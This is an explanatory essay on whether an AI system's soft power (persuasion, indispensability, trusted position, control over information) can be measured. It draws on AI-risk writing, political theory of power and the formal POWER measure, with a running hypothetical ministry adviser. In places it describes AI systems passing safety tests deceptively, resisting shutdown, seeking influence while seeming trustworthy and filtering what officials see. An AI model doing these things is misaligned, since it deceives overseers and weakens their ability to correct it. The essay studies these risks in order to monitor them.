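# Influence, trust and human dependence as forms of AI power, and whether they can be measured

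## Why researchers watch for power-seeking, and which kinds of power are hard to see

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has power if it can change outcomes. *Resource power* comes from things an auditor could count, such as computing hardware ("compute"), money, passwords and access to other machines. An AI system can also change outcomes through people, who may believe what it tells them, leave decisions to it or be unable to do their work without it. Here, *soft power* means power that works through people's beliefs, trust or dependence. The political scientist Joseph Nye used the phrase more narrowly, for the attraction that one state has for others.

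Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, want to identify dangerous systems before any harm occurs. The direct way would be to find out a system's goals, but nobody can yet do that reliably. Some researchers therefore hope to watch for *power-seeking*, which means acting to gain or keep power, whatever the power is for. Power-seeking is fairly easy to picture when the power is money or hardware, but much harder when it is an official's habit of believing a chatbot.

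### Why goals are hard to read

Developers choose a modern AI system's design, size, training procedure and criteria of success, but its goals emerge from training rather than being written in line by line. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that developers can often build a system that performs a task long before they understand how it does so, and that the system remains in many respects a black box. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained systems, has advanced since then. Yet Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who rejects much of the case for alarm, still grants in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that current systems are difficult to interpret and that bad goals may be hard to detect.

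Knowing what an agent was trained to do is not enough to tell what goal it learned. Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys, and when keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. When keys were scarce, an agent seeking chests and an agent seeking keys would have behaved in much the same way.

Testing has a different weakness. Suppose that a system plans ahead, has a harmful goal and has a fairly accurate picture of its own situation. If passing a safety test would help it towards that goal, it has a reason to pass. Good behaviour in the test then fits a harmless system and a harmful one equally well, and Carlsmith notes that engineers face almost nothing like this with planes or rockets, which may be dangerous but never try to look safer than they are. ("Goal" and "try" need not imply an inner life. Carlsmith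 applies such words to any system whose behaviour is close enough to planning that people can predict it by treating it as a planner.)

### The case for watching behaviour instead

The alternative rests on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, including power. Thorstad takes his wording of the claim from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove a version of the claim mathematically.

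*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that manages a company's supply chain. Backup suppliers help it when deliveries fail, and its own computing resources help it respond faster. A shutdown in a busy week would stop it from doing its job, so it has a reason to resist one. None of this requires a desire for power, and the same steps would help a system managing traffic or looking for a cure for cancer.

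If many goals lead to the same behaviour, an observer can look for the behaviour without knowing the goal, just as a bank auditor can look for missing money without knowing why it was taken. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps in the room. Someone who knew neither team's goal could still have noticed this behaviour.

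### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith wrote the most widely discussed statement of the worry while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asks about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and their picture of the world is good enough to show them what gaining or losing power would lead to. The argument then has six premises, all with the year 2070 as their horizon:

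1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars in total.
5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
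6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting reduction in what humanity's future could be worth.

Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later, though he calls such numbers unstable and subjective. He uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. This usually covers the same things as defining power as the ability to change outcomes. The definitions differ when a system could alter events in ways that serve no one, which counts as power only under the outcome-based definition.

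He singles out power-seeking because the harm from ordinary failures is contained. His example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the harm is limited to what the system already controls, and the operators can step in. The problem is harder to fix if the system hacks into other computers to plan better, or resists when the operators try to take the grid away from it, because it is then working against the repair.

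Carlsmith himself qualifies the argument in two ways. He presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about how systems will tend to turn out, so a grid controller could plan cleverly for its one favoured town without ever considering a plan that involves gaining power. He also notes in a footnote that systems with harmless objectives have reasons to seek some forms of power too. He fears power-seeking that the designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the objectives.

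Thorstad objects more strongly to the inference that an agent will pursue power because power would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that power would be useful to an agent therefore does not show that the agent will seek it, let alone that it will seek so much that humanity loses control. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on that last claim, and Thorstad finds no argument that establishes it. This is a serious objection to forecasts of catastrophe, but the case for monitoring requires only a reasonable chance that some systems with harmful goals would try to gain or keep power, and that the attempt would leave traces.

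### Christiano's influence-seeking systems

*What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes "influence-seeking" patterns, which tend to expand their own influence. Familiar examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies. Machine learning tries out enormous numbers of patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well in training. Once some of them involve a good understanding of the world, an influence-seeking pattern will score well too, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Such a pattern may therefore be hard to detect from its scores. Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen, but he worried that many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. However, training modifies successful systems step by step, so it might settle on roughly the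 right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to work.

In his story, such systems at first gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They provide services that people pay for and make sensible-looking policy recommendations, so more people consult them. Trying to reward trustworthy systems with more influence does not help much, because it makes seeming trustworthy the best way to gain influence. Much later, as bureaucracies and armies automate, leaders may discover that they hold authority in name only and that nothing happens when they give an order.

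"Influence" has a broader meaning in that account than in everyday speech. One commenter on the post complained that a journalist had taken it to mean social influence, when Christiano meant any tendency of a system to grow in power and numbers, which could end with robot armies. The term therefore covers both resource power and soft power, and it is still in use. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses influence-seekers alongside "reward-seekers", systems that aim at the reward itself, and warns that training away the kind that is easy to notice may produce the kind that is harder to remove.

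### What makes soft power hard to see

Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include some that are easy to observe and some that are hard. A system might hack, obtain money or compute, copy itself to other machines, increase people's reliance on it, or manipulate public debate. Usage logs track compute, accounts track money, and lists of permissions track credentials, and in each case something changes hands at a particular moment. There is no comparable record of reliance, which builds up in people's habits, often over months of good service, and they may not notice the change.

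General accounts of AI power-seeking tend to focus on what can be counted. Grey and Segerie define power-seeking as preserving options and acquiring resources. Their survey discusses human dependence on AI separately, among the risks that arise from society's use of AI even if no individual system behaves badly. But resources and influence can each be used to gain the other. An AI with money can pay people to do things, and an AI that users trust as an adviser can persuade them to spend money.

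The clearest case is an AI that can only talk. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines an old proposal to make AI safe by "boxing" it, which means letting it answer questions but do nothing else. The weak point, as people suspected from the start, is the person who reads the answers and acts on them.

### Four forms of soft power, in one ministry

A transport ministry might use an AI adviser to answer officials' questions with forecasts, summaries and draft recommendations. The adviser owns nothing, signs nothing, and has no budget, passwords or connection to any other system. The ministry controls the computers it runs on. The adviser would score zero on an inventory of resource power, but it could still have at least four forms of soft power.

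An AI adviser has the power of *persuading* if its conversations change what people believe or intend to do. For example, an official who favours a new railway line might go through the figures with the adviser and come away favouring a motorway. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. The definition deliberately leaves out the intention that "persuasion" usually implies, because a system may change minds without anyone meaning it to, and it is hard to say whether the system itself "intended" anything. It covers good arguments as well as *manipulation*, which is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. The paper also notes that a chatbot can build up trust over a long relationship and that someone can use this trust later. An official may therefore change her mind in one conversation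 partly because of a hundred earlier ones about something else.

*Being indispensable* is power that comes from dependence. A person or organisation depends on an AI to the extent that they would be worse off without it, even with the best substitute. Suppose that the ministry's own traffic modellers have retired and no other tool can produce the annual budget on time. Even if officials think poorly of the adviser's opinions and reject most of them, they will hesitate to switch it off, and may put up with faults they would not accept in something they could replace. If another product could take over within days, the ministry would lose little by switching, so it would not be dependent on the adviser, however heavily it used it.

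An adviser *holds a trusted position* when its output affects decisions because of its place in a procedure. The ministry might rule that no project reaches the minister without the adviser's cost estimate, or the minister might get into the habit of signing whatever it recommends. In both cases the adviser has *delegated authority*, meaning that it may make decisions or take actions on people's behalf, or that it settles them in practice. This authority doesn't depend on anyone finding its reasoning convincing. A junior official may think the cost estimate is absurd and still be unable to move the project forward.

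The remaining form is *shaping what decision-makers believe* by influencing what information reaches them. The minister reads a two-page summary of the consultation that lists three options but omits a fourth from the original submissions. The adviser has not argued with anyone and may never have communicated with the minister. Persuasion changes someone's view on a question they are already considering, whereas this form of power determines which questions and evidence they consider. Carlsmith has something similar in mind on a larger scale when he includes steering political debate or the direction of scientific research among the kinds of social influence open to an AI.

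These forms of influence overlap, and a real adviser would probably combine several of them, but detecting each one requires different observations. A researcher would compare people's beliefs before and after a conversation to detect persuasion, and look at what happens without the adviser to detect dependence. They would discover the missing fourth option only by going back to the submissions.

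### Having power and using it

Suppose the ministry accepts 98 of the adviser's 100 recommendations in a year. The adviser's *compliance rate*, the share of times people do what the AI advises, is 98 per cent. If the officials would have made the same 98 decisions on their own, the recommendations changed nothing. The adviser may still have a great deal of power, because the officials might have accepted 98 quite different recommendations just as readily. We cannot tell from the record of their decisions whether the adviser leads the ministry or happens to agree with it.

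Oberman's definitions count an AI's power over a person "exercised or not". He connects this with the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does. He also requires a measure of power to track steering rather than luck, and to be exactly zero when the AI's messages have no effect. For example, an adviser doesn't have power over traffic just because it correctly predicts that traffic will fall.

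Seeking power is different from having it. The ministry may have given the adviser its position for convenience, without the adviser doing anything to get it. A system can also seek power and fail. Carlsmith stresses that succeeding is far from trivial, since people notice, rivals compete and institutions push back.

### Three meanings of "goal-independent"

A *goal-independent measure* of power is one that someone can compute without knowing the AI's goals. People also associate the phrase with two other ideas.

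In the plain sense, a measure only has to work without knowledge of the AI's goals. To work out how far the adviser's messages could move the ministry's decisions from their usual course, an analyst needs to know about the messages and the ministry, but not what the adviser wants. A stricter sense also rules out assumptions about which goals are likely. Some measures avoid naming a goal by averaging over many possible ones, which requires assuming how likely each goal is. Oberman wants his measures to be "prior-free", so they cannot rely on that assumption.

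A measure might also be independent of any view about what is good for the people under the influence. Counting the officials who changed their minds about the motorway requires no such view, but counting cases of *overreliance* does. Overreliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have done better, so somebody has to know which decision was right. Oberman's work shows that a measure can easily have one kind of independence without the other. His measure of the AI's power needs no goals from anyone, but to get a single number for what the human has lost, he calculates it from what that person valued at the start.

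Finally, "goal-independent" can mean that a rise in the measure is a warning sign whatever the AI's goals are. This is an empirical claim, and it does not follow from how the measure is computed. Officials may consult the adviser twice as often as last year because its forecasts have improved. A measure that uses no information about the adviser's goals or the ministry's interests would show the same increase in that case as it would for an adviser that was quietly making itself impossible to remove.

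## How political science has tried to measure influence

In the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists argued about how to measure influence as they studied who ran American cities. Sociologists regularly found that power was highly centralised, while political scientists regularly found that it was widely spread. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz, attributed the disagreement to the two camps' assumptions and methods. Anyone who measures the influence of an AI system likewise risks choosing a method that determines the result in advance.

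### Dahl's difference between two probabilities

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl of Yale University defined one person's power over another as the extent to which the first, A, can make the second, B, act differently from how B would have acted anyway. Later researchers have mostly started from this definition or argued with it. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and "commanding" the drivers to keep to the right. They all do so, but nobody would credit him with power over them. A policeman who waves the same traffic into a side street does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on.

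Dahl turned this idea into a subtraction:

M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

P stands for probability and M for *Macht*, the German word for power. In one of Dahl's examples, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves the chance at 1 in 100, so M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100 and M is 0.98.

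Suppose the transport ministry approves 30 per cent of projects unprompted and 75 per cent of those its AI adviser recommends. M is then 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, or 45 percentage points. The compliance rate is 75 per cent, but if the recommended projects are otherwise like the rest, the ministry would have approved about 30 in every 100 of them anyway.

M is goal-independent in the plain sense that its calculation does not include what the adviser wants, and Dahl says explicitly that it does not depend on A's intent. He also allows negative values. If a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming, the father has a large effect, but it is the opposite of what he wants. Dahl restricted power to relations among people, mainly to keep the subject manageable, but the formula works equally well if A is a machine.

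A value of M applies to one kind of response by one set of people. Dahl compares his own ability to bring ten reluctant students to a Friday examination with the New Haven police's ability to stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. He finds no valid way to combine the number of people, the range of behaviour and the change in probability into a single scale. An adviser with an M of 0.45 on road projects and one with an M of 0.10 on the whole national budget therefore cannot be ranked by arithmetic alone.

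### When the record misleads

M compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but the ministry's files record only what happened. If the ministry will approve 30 of 100 projects whatever anyone says, an adviser that predicts its decisions perfectly will recommend exactly those 30. Its recommendations make no difference, so its true M is zero. But in the files, all 30 recommended projects passed and none of the other 70 did. Subtracting one approval rate from the other would give 100 points, the highest possible score.

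Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by influence, using recorded votes from 1946 to 1954. A senator who took no position beforehand and voted the way he expected the majority to vote would rank at the top, even though the Senate would be influencing him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Solving it required observing what senators did before each vote, and he doubted that anyone could collect such data in large amounts. A ministry with an AI adviser could more easily measure its adviser's influence by withholding the recommendations on a random selection of projects and comparing the results.

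Even if the result of zero is correct, officials might still have followed different advice. The formula also requires an action by A to compare with inaction, but a powerful adviser may influence officials without acting. If officials expect the adviser to give a tram line a poor score, they may drop the proposal before asking for advice.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. In Dahl's study of New Haven, the mayor was good at judging what a local body called the CAC would accept, and the CAC never vetoed his proposals. Dahl took that as evidence that the CAC was virtually powerless. *Two Faces of Power* points out that the CAC might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives the converse case of a president who sends Congress only the bills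 it is likely to pass, and who gains no power over Congress by winning every vote. So a year of perfect agreement between adviser and ministry could mean that either one is deferring to the other.

### Matters that never reach a decision

Dahl studied important decisions in New Haven, noted who proposed or vetoed what, and counted each person's successes and defeats. Bachrach and Baratz objected that such a count leaves out everything that never came up for decision. They called it *nondecision-making* when prevailing values, rules of procedure and existing power relations prevent a grievance from becoming an issue. Dahl's count would not include the bus route missing from the minister's summary as a defeat for anyone.

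Nobody can observe a non-event, but Bachrach and Baratz argue that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the obstacles to raising it. They cite a study of a small town, given the pseudonym Springdale, where school administrators had real complaints but kept them to themselves, although no one had ruled against them. The administrators knew that the town's leaders held rural values and that the town traditionally settled every issue unanimously.

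Comparing similar places can also help. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson studied two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago took action in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue. A researcher could use the same design to compare two ministries, only one of which has an AI adviser, by listing the topics that reach each minister. It would be hard to find two ministries that are alike in other respects.

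Bachrach and Baratz also ask why people comply. They use "power" only for cases in which B gives way to A for fear of a penalty. They call it authority when B complies because the demand seems reasonable by B's own values, and manipulation when B complies without recognising that anyone has demanded anything. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. The man stops, but as a trained soldier he would also have obeyed an unarmed sentry, so the gun had no effect.

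By that standard, an adviser that threatens nobody has no "power", though it may have a good deal of influence or authority. One official may approve a project because the adviser's reasoning is sound, and another may approve it because the adviser's summary hid the alternative. The two approvals look the same on file, so they would count equally toward M.

### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz's account of power still required somebody to have a grievance, even a private one. In their later book they held that if there is no conflict, open or hidden, the researcher must presume that people agree. Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), rejected that presumption. He argued that A can also exercise power over B by shaping what B wants, and that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising. People may accept their position because they can imagine no alternative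 or have come to think it natural. Lukes called this shaping of wants the third dimension of power, after winning open disputes and controlling the agenda.

Suppose the adviser ranks every project for five years by the minutes of driving time it saves. The officials may gradually come to care about driving time and lose interest in bus passengers. They would have no complaints, and would say in a survey that the adviser gives them exactly what they want. Neither Dahl's count nor a search for hidden grievances would detect the adviser's influence.

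To find the influence, a researcher would have to know what the officials would otherwise have wanted. Lukes says such cases involve a latent conflict between the interests of those who exercise power and the "real interests" of the people they exclude. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, had already argued against that idea that if an analyst may assign real interests to people who deny having them, no behaviour could ever prove the analyst wrong. Lukes answers that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute.

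Interviews before and after the adviser's arrival, with a similar ministry for comparison, could establish that the adviser had changed the officials' priorities, but not that the change was bad for anyone. A good teacher also changes what people want, and the officials may have learned something true about roads.

Lukes accepts that this requires a value judgement, and thinks that identifying power always does. People affect one another all the time, so calling some effects "power" means judging which ones matter. For the same reason, *Power and Luck* rejects the hope that people with different politics could share a purely analytical account of who has power. Dahl's formula contains no such judgement once the researcher has chosen which response to measure, but he leaves that choice to the researcher. A ministry that monitored only the adviser's effect on spending would already have decided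 that the adviser's effect on bus passengers was less important.

### Power as the other side's need

The sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when what A provides is important to B, and less when B can easily get it elsewhere. A can have power over B without any command, dispute or change of mind.

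If the adviser's forecasts save the ministry £10 million a year and a rival product would save £9 million, the ministry would lose £1 million a year by switching. If the rival goes out of business and nothing replaces it, the ministry would lose £10 million a year by giving up the adviser. Its dependence has grown tenfold although the adviser has done nothing new. Someone watching only the adviser's behaviour for signs of power-seeking would miss this change. The most direct way to check such estimates is to remove the adviser and see what people can still do.

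For Emerson, dependence runs in both directions, and the side that needs the other less has the advantage. This is hard to measure when one side is an AI. An analyst can estimate what the ministry would lose without the AI adviser by learning what the ministry values, even if the AI's goals are unknown. But to estimate what the adviser would lose if the ministry stopped using it, the analyst would have to know what the adviser values, if it values anything.

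Dependence may also exist without anyone being able to use it. A ministry cannot function without electricity, but that gives the power cables no influence over it. Dependence would give an AI system the kind of power Emerson had in mind only if the system could withhold its help or attach conditions to it. Otherwise the advantage may go to the company that sells the system. Even then, a ministry's dependence on the system can change outcomes, because officials who cannot do without it will put up with its faults.

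### Preferences, and power that nobody uses

Jack Nagel's *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) resolves the cases of the chameleon and the silent adviser by defining power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. The chameleon's preferences do not cause the Senate's votes, so the chameleon has no power. If officials drop a tram line because they know the adviser opposes it, the adviser's preference has caused the result, so the adviser has power even though it never spoke.

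A measure built on Nagel's definition is goal-dependent, because the analyst has to know the actor's preferences. The analyst can often learn a city councillor's preferences by asking, or by looking at what the councillor has fought for. Nobody can yet reliably establish an AI system's preferences, so the measure would be least usable on the systems that people most want to check.

Part of his idea can be tested without assuming that the adviser wants anything. Engineers could change how the adviser scores trams, tell the officials about the change, and see whether they propose more tram lines. This would test whether outcomes depend on the adviser's dispositions, including when people act in anticipation of them. It would not identify which outcomes the adviser was aiming at.

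In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss warned against two confusions. The "exercise fallacy" is treating power as nothing more than its use, although a person who could do something has the power to do it even if they never will. The "vehicle fallacy" is treating power as the same thing as the resources that produce it. We risk the exercise fallacy if we measure the adviser's power by counting its successful recommendations, and the vehicle fallacy if we measure it by listing its computers and passwords.

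Dahl's wording is inconsistent on the first point. As Lukes notes, Dahl writes in one sentence about what A *can* get B to do and in another about a *successful attempt*, and his method in New Haven follows the second. Lukes later found a similar mistake in his own book, which had defined power as affecting people against their interests. He came to think that power is a capacity, which its owner may never use or may use for other people's benefit. On the second point, Bachrach and Baratz suggest that the United States committed something like the vehicle fallacy during the Chinese civil war, when it sent large amounts of arms to Chiang Kai-shek's government and mistook the instruments of power for power itself.

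Empirical researchers nevertheless have a reason for preferring to count what happened. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia article, records that Dahl and the social scientist Herbert Simon objected to drawing conclusions from a potential that might never be used, and that research consistently finds some potential power unused. A claim about capacity is a claim about what would happen under conditions that may not have arisen. Controlled tests can create some of those conditions, which makes unused capacity easier to study in an AI adviser than in a senator.

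### The Banzhaf index

One well-known measure of capacity leaves out preferences by design. The American lawyer John Banzhaf published it in 1965 to show that a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to that member's power. He discussed the county board of Nassau County, New York, where six representatives held 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and a majority needed 58. Any two of the three representatives with the most votes could win together, and no coalition could win without two of them. The representative with 21 votes could therefore never change a result and, like the representatives with 2 votes each, had no power.

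A member is *decisive* if changing that member's vote would change the result. The index, in the form used here, is the probability that a member is decisive when every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin.

When a committee of five in the ministry decides by simple majority, a member is decisive if the other four split two against two. Those four can vote in 16 ways, 6 of which are even splits, so each member is decisive with probability 6/16, or 0.375.

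Now suppose that two of the members always follow the AI adviser, which has no vote, so their own opinions have no effect. The adviser in effect controls two votes, and its advice decides the outcome unless the other three members all vote the same way. Three people can vote in 8 ways, and in 6 of them they disagree, so the adviser is decisive with probability 6/8, or 0.75. An independent member is now decisive only when the other two independents both vote against the adviser's side, which happens in 2 of the 8 combinations of their votes and the advice. Each independent member's probability of being decisive has fallen from 0.375 to 0.25, although each still has one vote.

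The adviser does not need complete obedience to have influence. Suppose that each of the two members independently follows the adviser half the time and otherwise votes by coin toss. The adviser's effect is then halved to 0.375, which equals that of a full member in the original committee.

The index is closely related to Dahl's M. With two loyal followers, a proposal passes with probability 7/8 when the adviser supports it and 1/8 when the adviser opposes it, so the difference is again 0.75. The index relies on assumptions for the comparison that Dahl could not find in the records, and it scores the chameleon correctly if the analyst knows who is following whom. If the adviser only predicts how the two members will vote, reversing its advice would change nothing, and the adviser scores zero. The analyst cannot tell from observed agreement which of the two calculations to use.

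Critics object that real votes are not coin tosses. If two members always vote with the government and two always vote against it, the fifth member decides every question, yet the index still gives all five the same 0.375. The statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues pointed out that coin-toss voting would make big elections much closer than they are, so the index poorly estimates how often a vote will matter in practice.

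Defenders of the index reply that it is meant to describe the power a set of rules gives each seat, before anyone knows who will sit there or what they will want, and not to forecast. People who write a constitution need that information, and they should not build today's party loyalties into the rules. The reply applies fairly well to AI, since an analyst who does not know an adviser's goals is in much the same position as someone writing a constitution.

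It is less convincing for the adviser example, however. The two members follow the AI out of habit, not because a committee rule makes them, so someone has to observe the habit, and it may change after one bad recommendation. Treating all votes as equally likely is also an assumption about what people want, so the index is goal-independent in the plain sense but not prior-free. The same choice arises in formal models of AI agents. A measure called POWER averages over possible goals, while comparisons by set inclusion avoid the average by testing whether one agent can reach everything another can. The index also starts from an existing proposal, so it would miss any influence the adviser had by drafting the proposals.

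### Whether an AI system can hold power itself

All of these theories were about people and institutions. One could apply their formulas to an AI adviser and still say that the power belongs to the company behind it, and that the AI is only a tool. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that this answer is becoming less adequate.

Lazar uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for automated systems used to exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He agrees that a system that carries out pre-programmed rules may be only a tool, and that if designers or users have effective control over a system, they are the ones with power. But if the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, perhaps the system itself exercises power.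 Roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have done otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases, though he does not claim that they are conscious or morally responsible.

He suggests looking at how strongly A can affect B, how much of B's life A can affect, and how many people A can affect. The number of people matters even if the effect on each is tiny. A system that raised each of ten million voters' chance of choosing a candidate by half a percentage point would move about 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, but an experiment on a few hundred of those voters would probably not detect the effect.

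The condition about control is open to challenge. The company that runs a chatbot can retrain, restrict or withdraw it, and Lazar himself describes OpenAI's safety rules as a way of using the model to govern users. If he is right, at least some of the power over users belongs to OpenAI. He could reply that a company that can switch a system off may still be unable to supervise millions of conversations or foresee how each will affect the user. That is plausible, but it makes effective control a matter of degree, and he gives no way to measure it.

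"Could have done otherwise" is also hard to apply. A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question because the software picks words partly at random, but random variation is not much like choice. If the phrase means only that different training or instructions would have produced different answers, it also applies to a thermostat, which would have acted differently at another setting. Lazar restricts power to agents and sets aside the view that social structures, such as norms and networks of roles, have power of their own. A sceptic could say that a trained model is more like a structure than an agent, since it too shapes people's lives without anybody having decided on each effect. Lazar needs an account of agency that excludes thermostats but does not require everything that makes a person an agent. He says only that the conditions are quite different from those for moral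 agency.

His concluding definition raises a further difficulty. It describes power over someone as the ability to affect them significantly "but not vice versa", and the ministry can affect its adviser very significantly by replacing it. Under this definition, the adviser would have no power over the ministry at first, and would gain it only when the officials could no longer bring themselves to switch it off. Dahl's formula would have counted the adviser's influence from the first project the adviser got approved.

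## Where influence enters the formal measures of an AI's power

The Banzhaf index scored the ministry's adviser by averaging over possible votes. Researchers who study AI agents take a similar average over the possible goals of an agent whose actual goal is unknown. Their best-known measure is called POWER. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) based it on the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The definition does not mention influence over people, but such influence counts towards POWER if the analyst's model includes those people.

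### How POWER works

POWER applies to a *Markov decision process*, a simplified world made up of states and actions. At each step the agent is in one state and chooses an action, and that state and action alone determine how likely each next state is. A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning every state a number, which is higher for states that serve the goal better. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1.

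For a single goal R, we can measure how well placed an agent is in state s by the total discounted reward it would collect under the best possible policy, written V*_R(s). POWER averages this over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already in that state and can no longer affect its reward. They then multiply by (1 − γ)/γ to turn the total into an average per step, so that POWER does not grow merely because the future is long.

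Somebody still has to choose which goals to average over and how much weight to give each one. In one of the paper's examples, the reward for each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck for ever in one state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, the figure is n/(n + 1). (An older measure, *empowerment*, needs no goals: it is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later observations, or the most information the actions could carry.)

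### People as part of the environment

The formula has no term for compute or money. They raise POWER only if they let the agent reach states it otherwise could not, and a person who acts on the agent's advice can have the same effect. In the model, people are part of the environment, so their willingness to follow advice affects how likely each next state is, given the agent's action.

Suppose the transport ministry will keep an existing road unless it decides to replace it with a motorway or a tram line. The adviser makes one recommendation. Officials follow it with probability p, whatever it is, and otherwise keep the road. The result is permanent. We do not know the adviser's goal, so we give the three outcomes independent random rewards between 0 and 1.

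The adviser's best policy is to recommend the outcome with the highest reward. If the officials follow the advice, the adviser gets the best of three random numbers, which averages 0.75. If they don't, it gets the existing road, which averages 0.5. Its POWER is therefore

0.75p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.25p

This comes to 0.55 if officials follow the advice 20 per cent of the time, 0.725 if they follow it 90 per cent of the time, and 0.75 if the adviser controls the decision directly. A system with no influence would still score 0.5, because the existing road happens to suit some goals, so it makes more sense to compare the amounts above 0.5, which are 0.05, 0.225 and 0.25. Even without a budget or passwords, an adviser that officials follow 90 per cent of the time has 90 per cent of the extra power that direct control would bring.

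The calculation depends on an accurate value of p, which has to describe how officials would respond to any of the three recommendations. Nobody can estimate p from the ministry's files if the adviser has only ever recommended what officials already favoured. The example also keeps p fixed. If trust grew with experience, it would have to be part of the model's state.

Suppose that the officials dislike trams, so they follow advice to build a motorway 90 per cent of the time but always ignore advice to build a tram line. The adviser can now aim only for the better of two outcomes, so its POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65. The drop from 0.725 is modest on average, but its size depends on what the system wants. A system that wanted only the tram line would lose all its power, since the tram line would never be built whatever it recommended, while one that wanted only the motorway would lose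 none.

POWER can also overstate influence, because it is calculated as if the agent followed the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Similarly, some sequence of words might persuade a hostile minister to build the tram line, but the adviser may have no idea what it is. They therefore replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example is an agent that could reach five end states but at first acts at random because it doesn't know what its actions do. If rewards are uniformly distributed, its POWER starts at 1/2, rises to 3/4 when it has learned how to reach three of the end states, and reaches 5/6 when it can reach all five. Under this version, an adviser gains power by becoming better at persuasion, even if the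 officials are no more trusting than before.

### Trust compared with money, compute and access

A trusting official and a bank balance count equally in the formula if they make the same outcomes reachable, but collecting data on them is very different.

| | Is there a ledger? | Can the AI transfer it? | Who can revoke it? | Does it hold for every request? | Does it exist only in other people's beliefs? |
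|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, an account | Yes, by paying someone | A bank or a court | For anything on sale | Partly |
| Compute | Yes, usage logs | Yes, if the provider allows it | The provider or owner | For any program that fits | No |
| Access | Yes, a list of permissions | Often, by sharing a password | An administrator | Only for the systems listed | No |
| Trust | No | Only if people accept the recommendation | Each person separately | No, it varies by topic and person | Yes |

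Money depends on belief too. A shopkeeper accepts it because she expects others to accept it from her, but her belief is about money in general. If an official decides that the adviser is unreliable, the adviser keeps its bank balance but may quickly lose its influence over that official.

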